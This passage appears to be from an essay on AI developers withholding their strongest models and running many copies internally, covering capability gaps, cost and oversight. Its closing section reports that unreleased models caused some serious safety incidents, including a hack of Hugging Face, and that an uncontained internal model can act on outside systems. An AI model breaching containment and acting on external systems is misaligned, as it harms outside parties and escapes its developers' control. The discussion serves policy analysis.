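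Other models may never be released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes Model 2, which appears to be stronger than Mythos 5, then Anthropic's best. Anthropic's staff were using both heavily for coding, agent work and generating training data. The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, so Model 2 isn't necessarily a sign of a new policy. Its use shows that a model can do a lot of work before anyone outside the company has used it. In November, an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of another unreleased model.

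A developer that kept a human-level system to itself could still run a great many copies. A tenth of the chips Anthropic was using in December 2025 could have done the work of about 1.7 million people at GPT-5's rate. The copies would far outnumber the company's staff, but the public would see no new product and no sudden change in the job market. Ord similarly argues that if developers used heavy inference mainly to train their next model, governments would know less about what the best systems could do and would have less time to prepare.

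Withholding the system would also make it harder for followers to catch up. They couldn't distil a model they can't use, and they might not know that its methods worked. Withholding already makes public comparisons like Raschka's understate the leaders' advantage, as he acknowledges. For the nine weeks between the announcements of Mythos Preview and Fable 5, only Anthropic and the organisations it selected could use a model of that class. With a similar delay, a public lag of three months would mean an actual lag of about five.

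The policy would be expensive, though, because the developer would have to keep selling an older model while rivals released better ones. Chips running internal copies also couldn't be used for customers, who currently pay Anthropic nearly seven times what it costs to serve them. A company would accept this only if it thought the risks of release were serious or the copies' research was worth more than the lost sales.

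Keeping the copies internal also wouldn't protect the public from them. Mills notes that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Customers can't misuse an internal model, but it can still act on systems outside the company if its developer fails to contain it.

Some people at the companies favour a compromise in which the developer keeps its strongest models in-house and gives outsiders access only through particular products, such as tools for science or business. Customers would then buy the results of the copies' work, and the developer would decide which kinds of work to offer.
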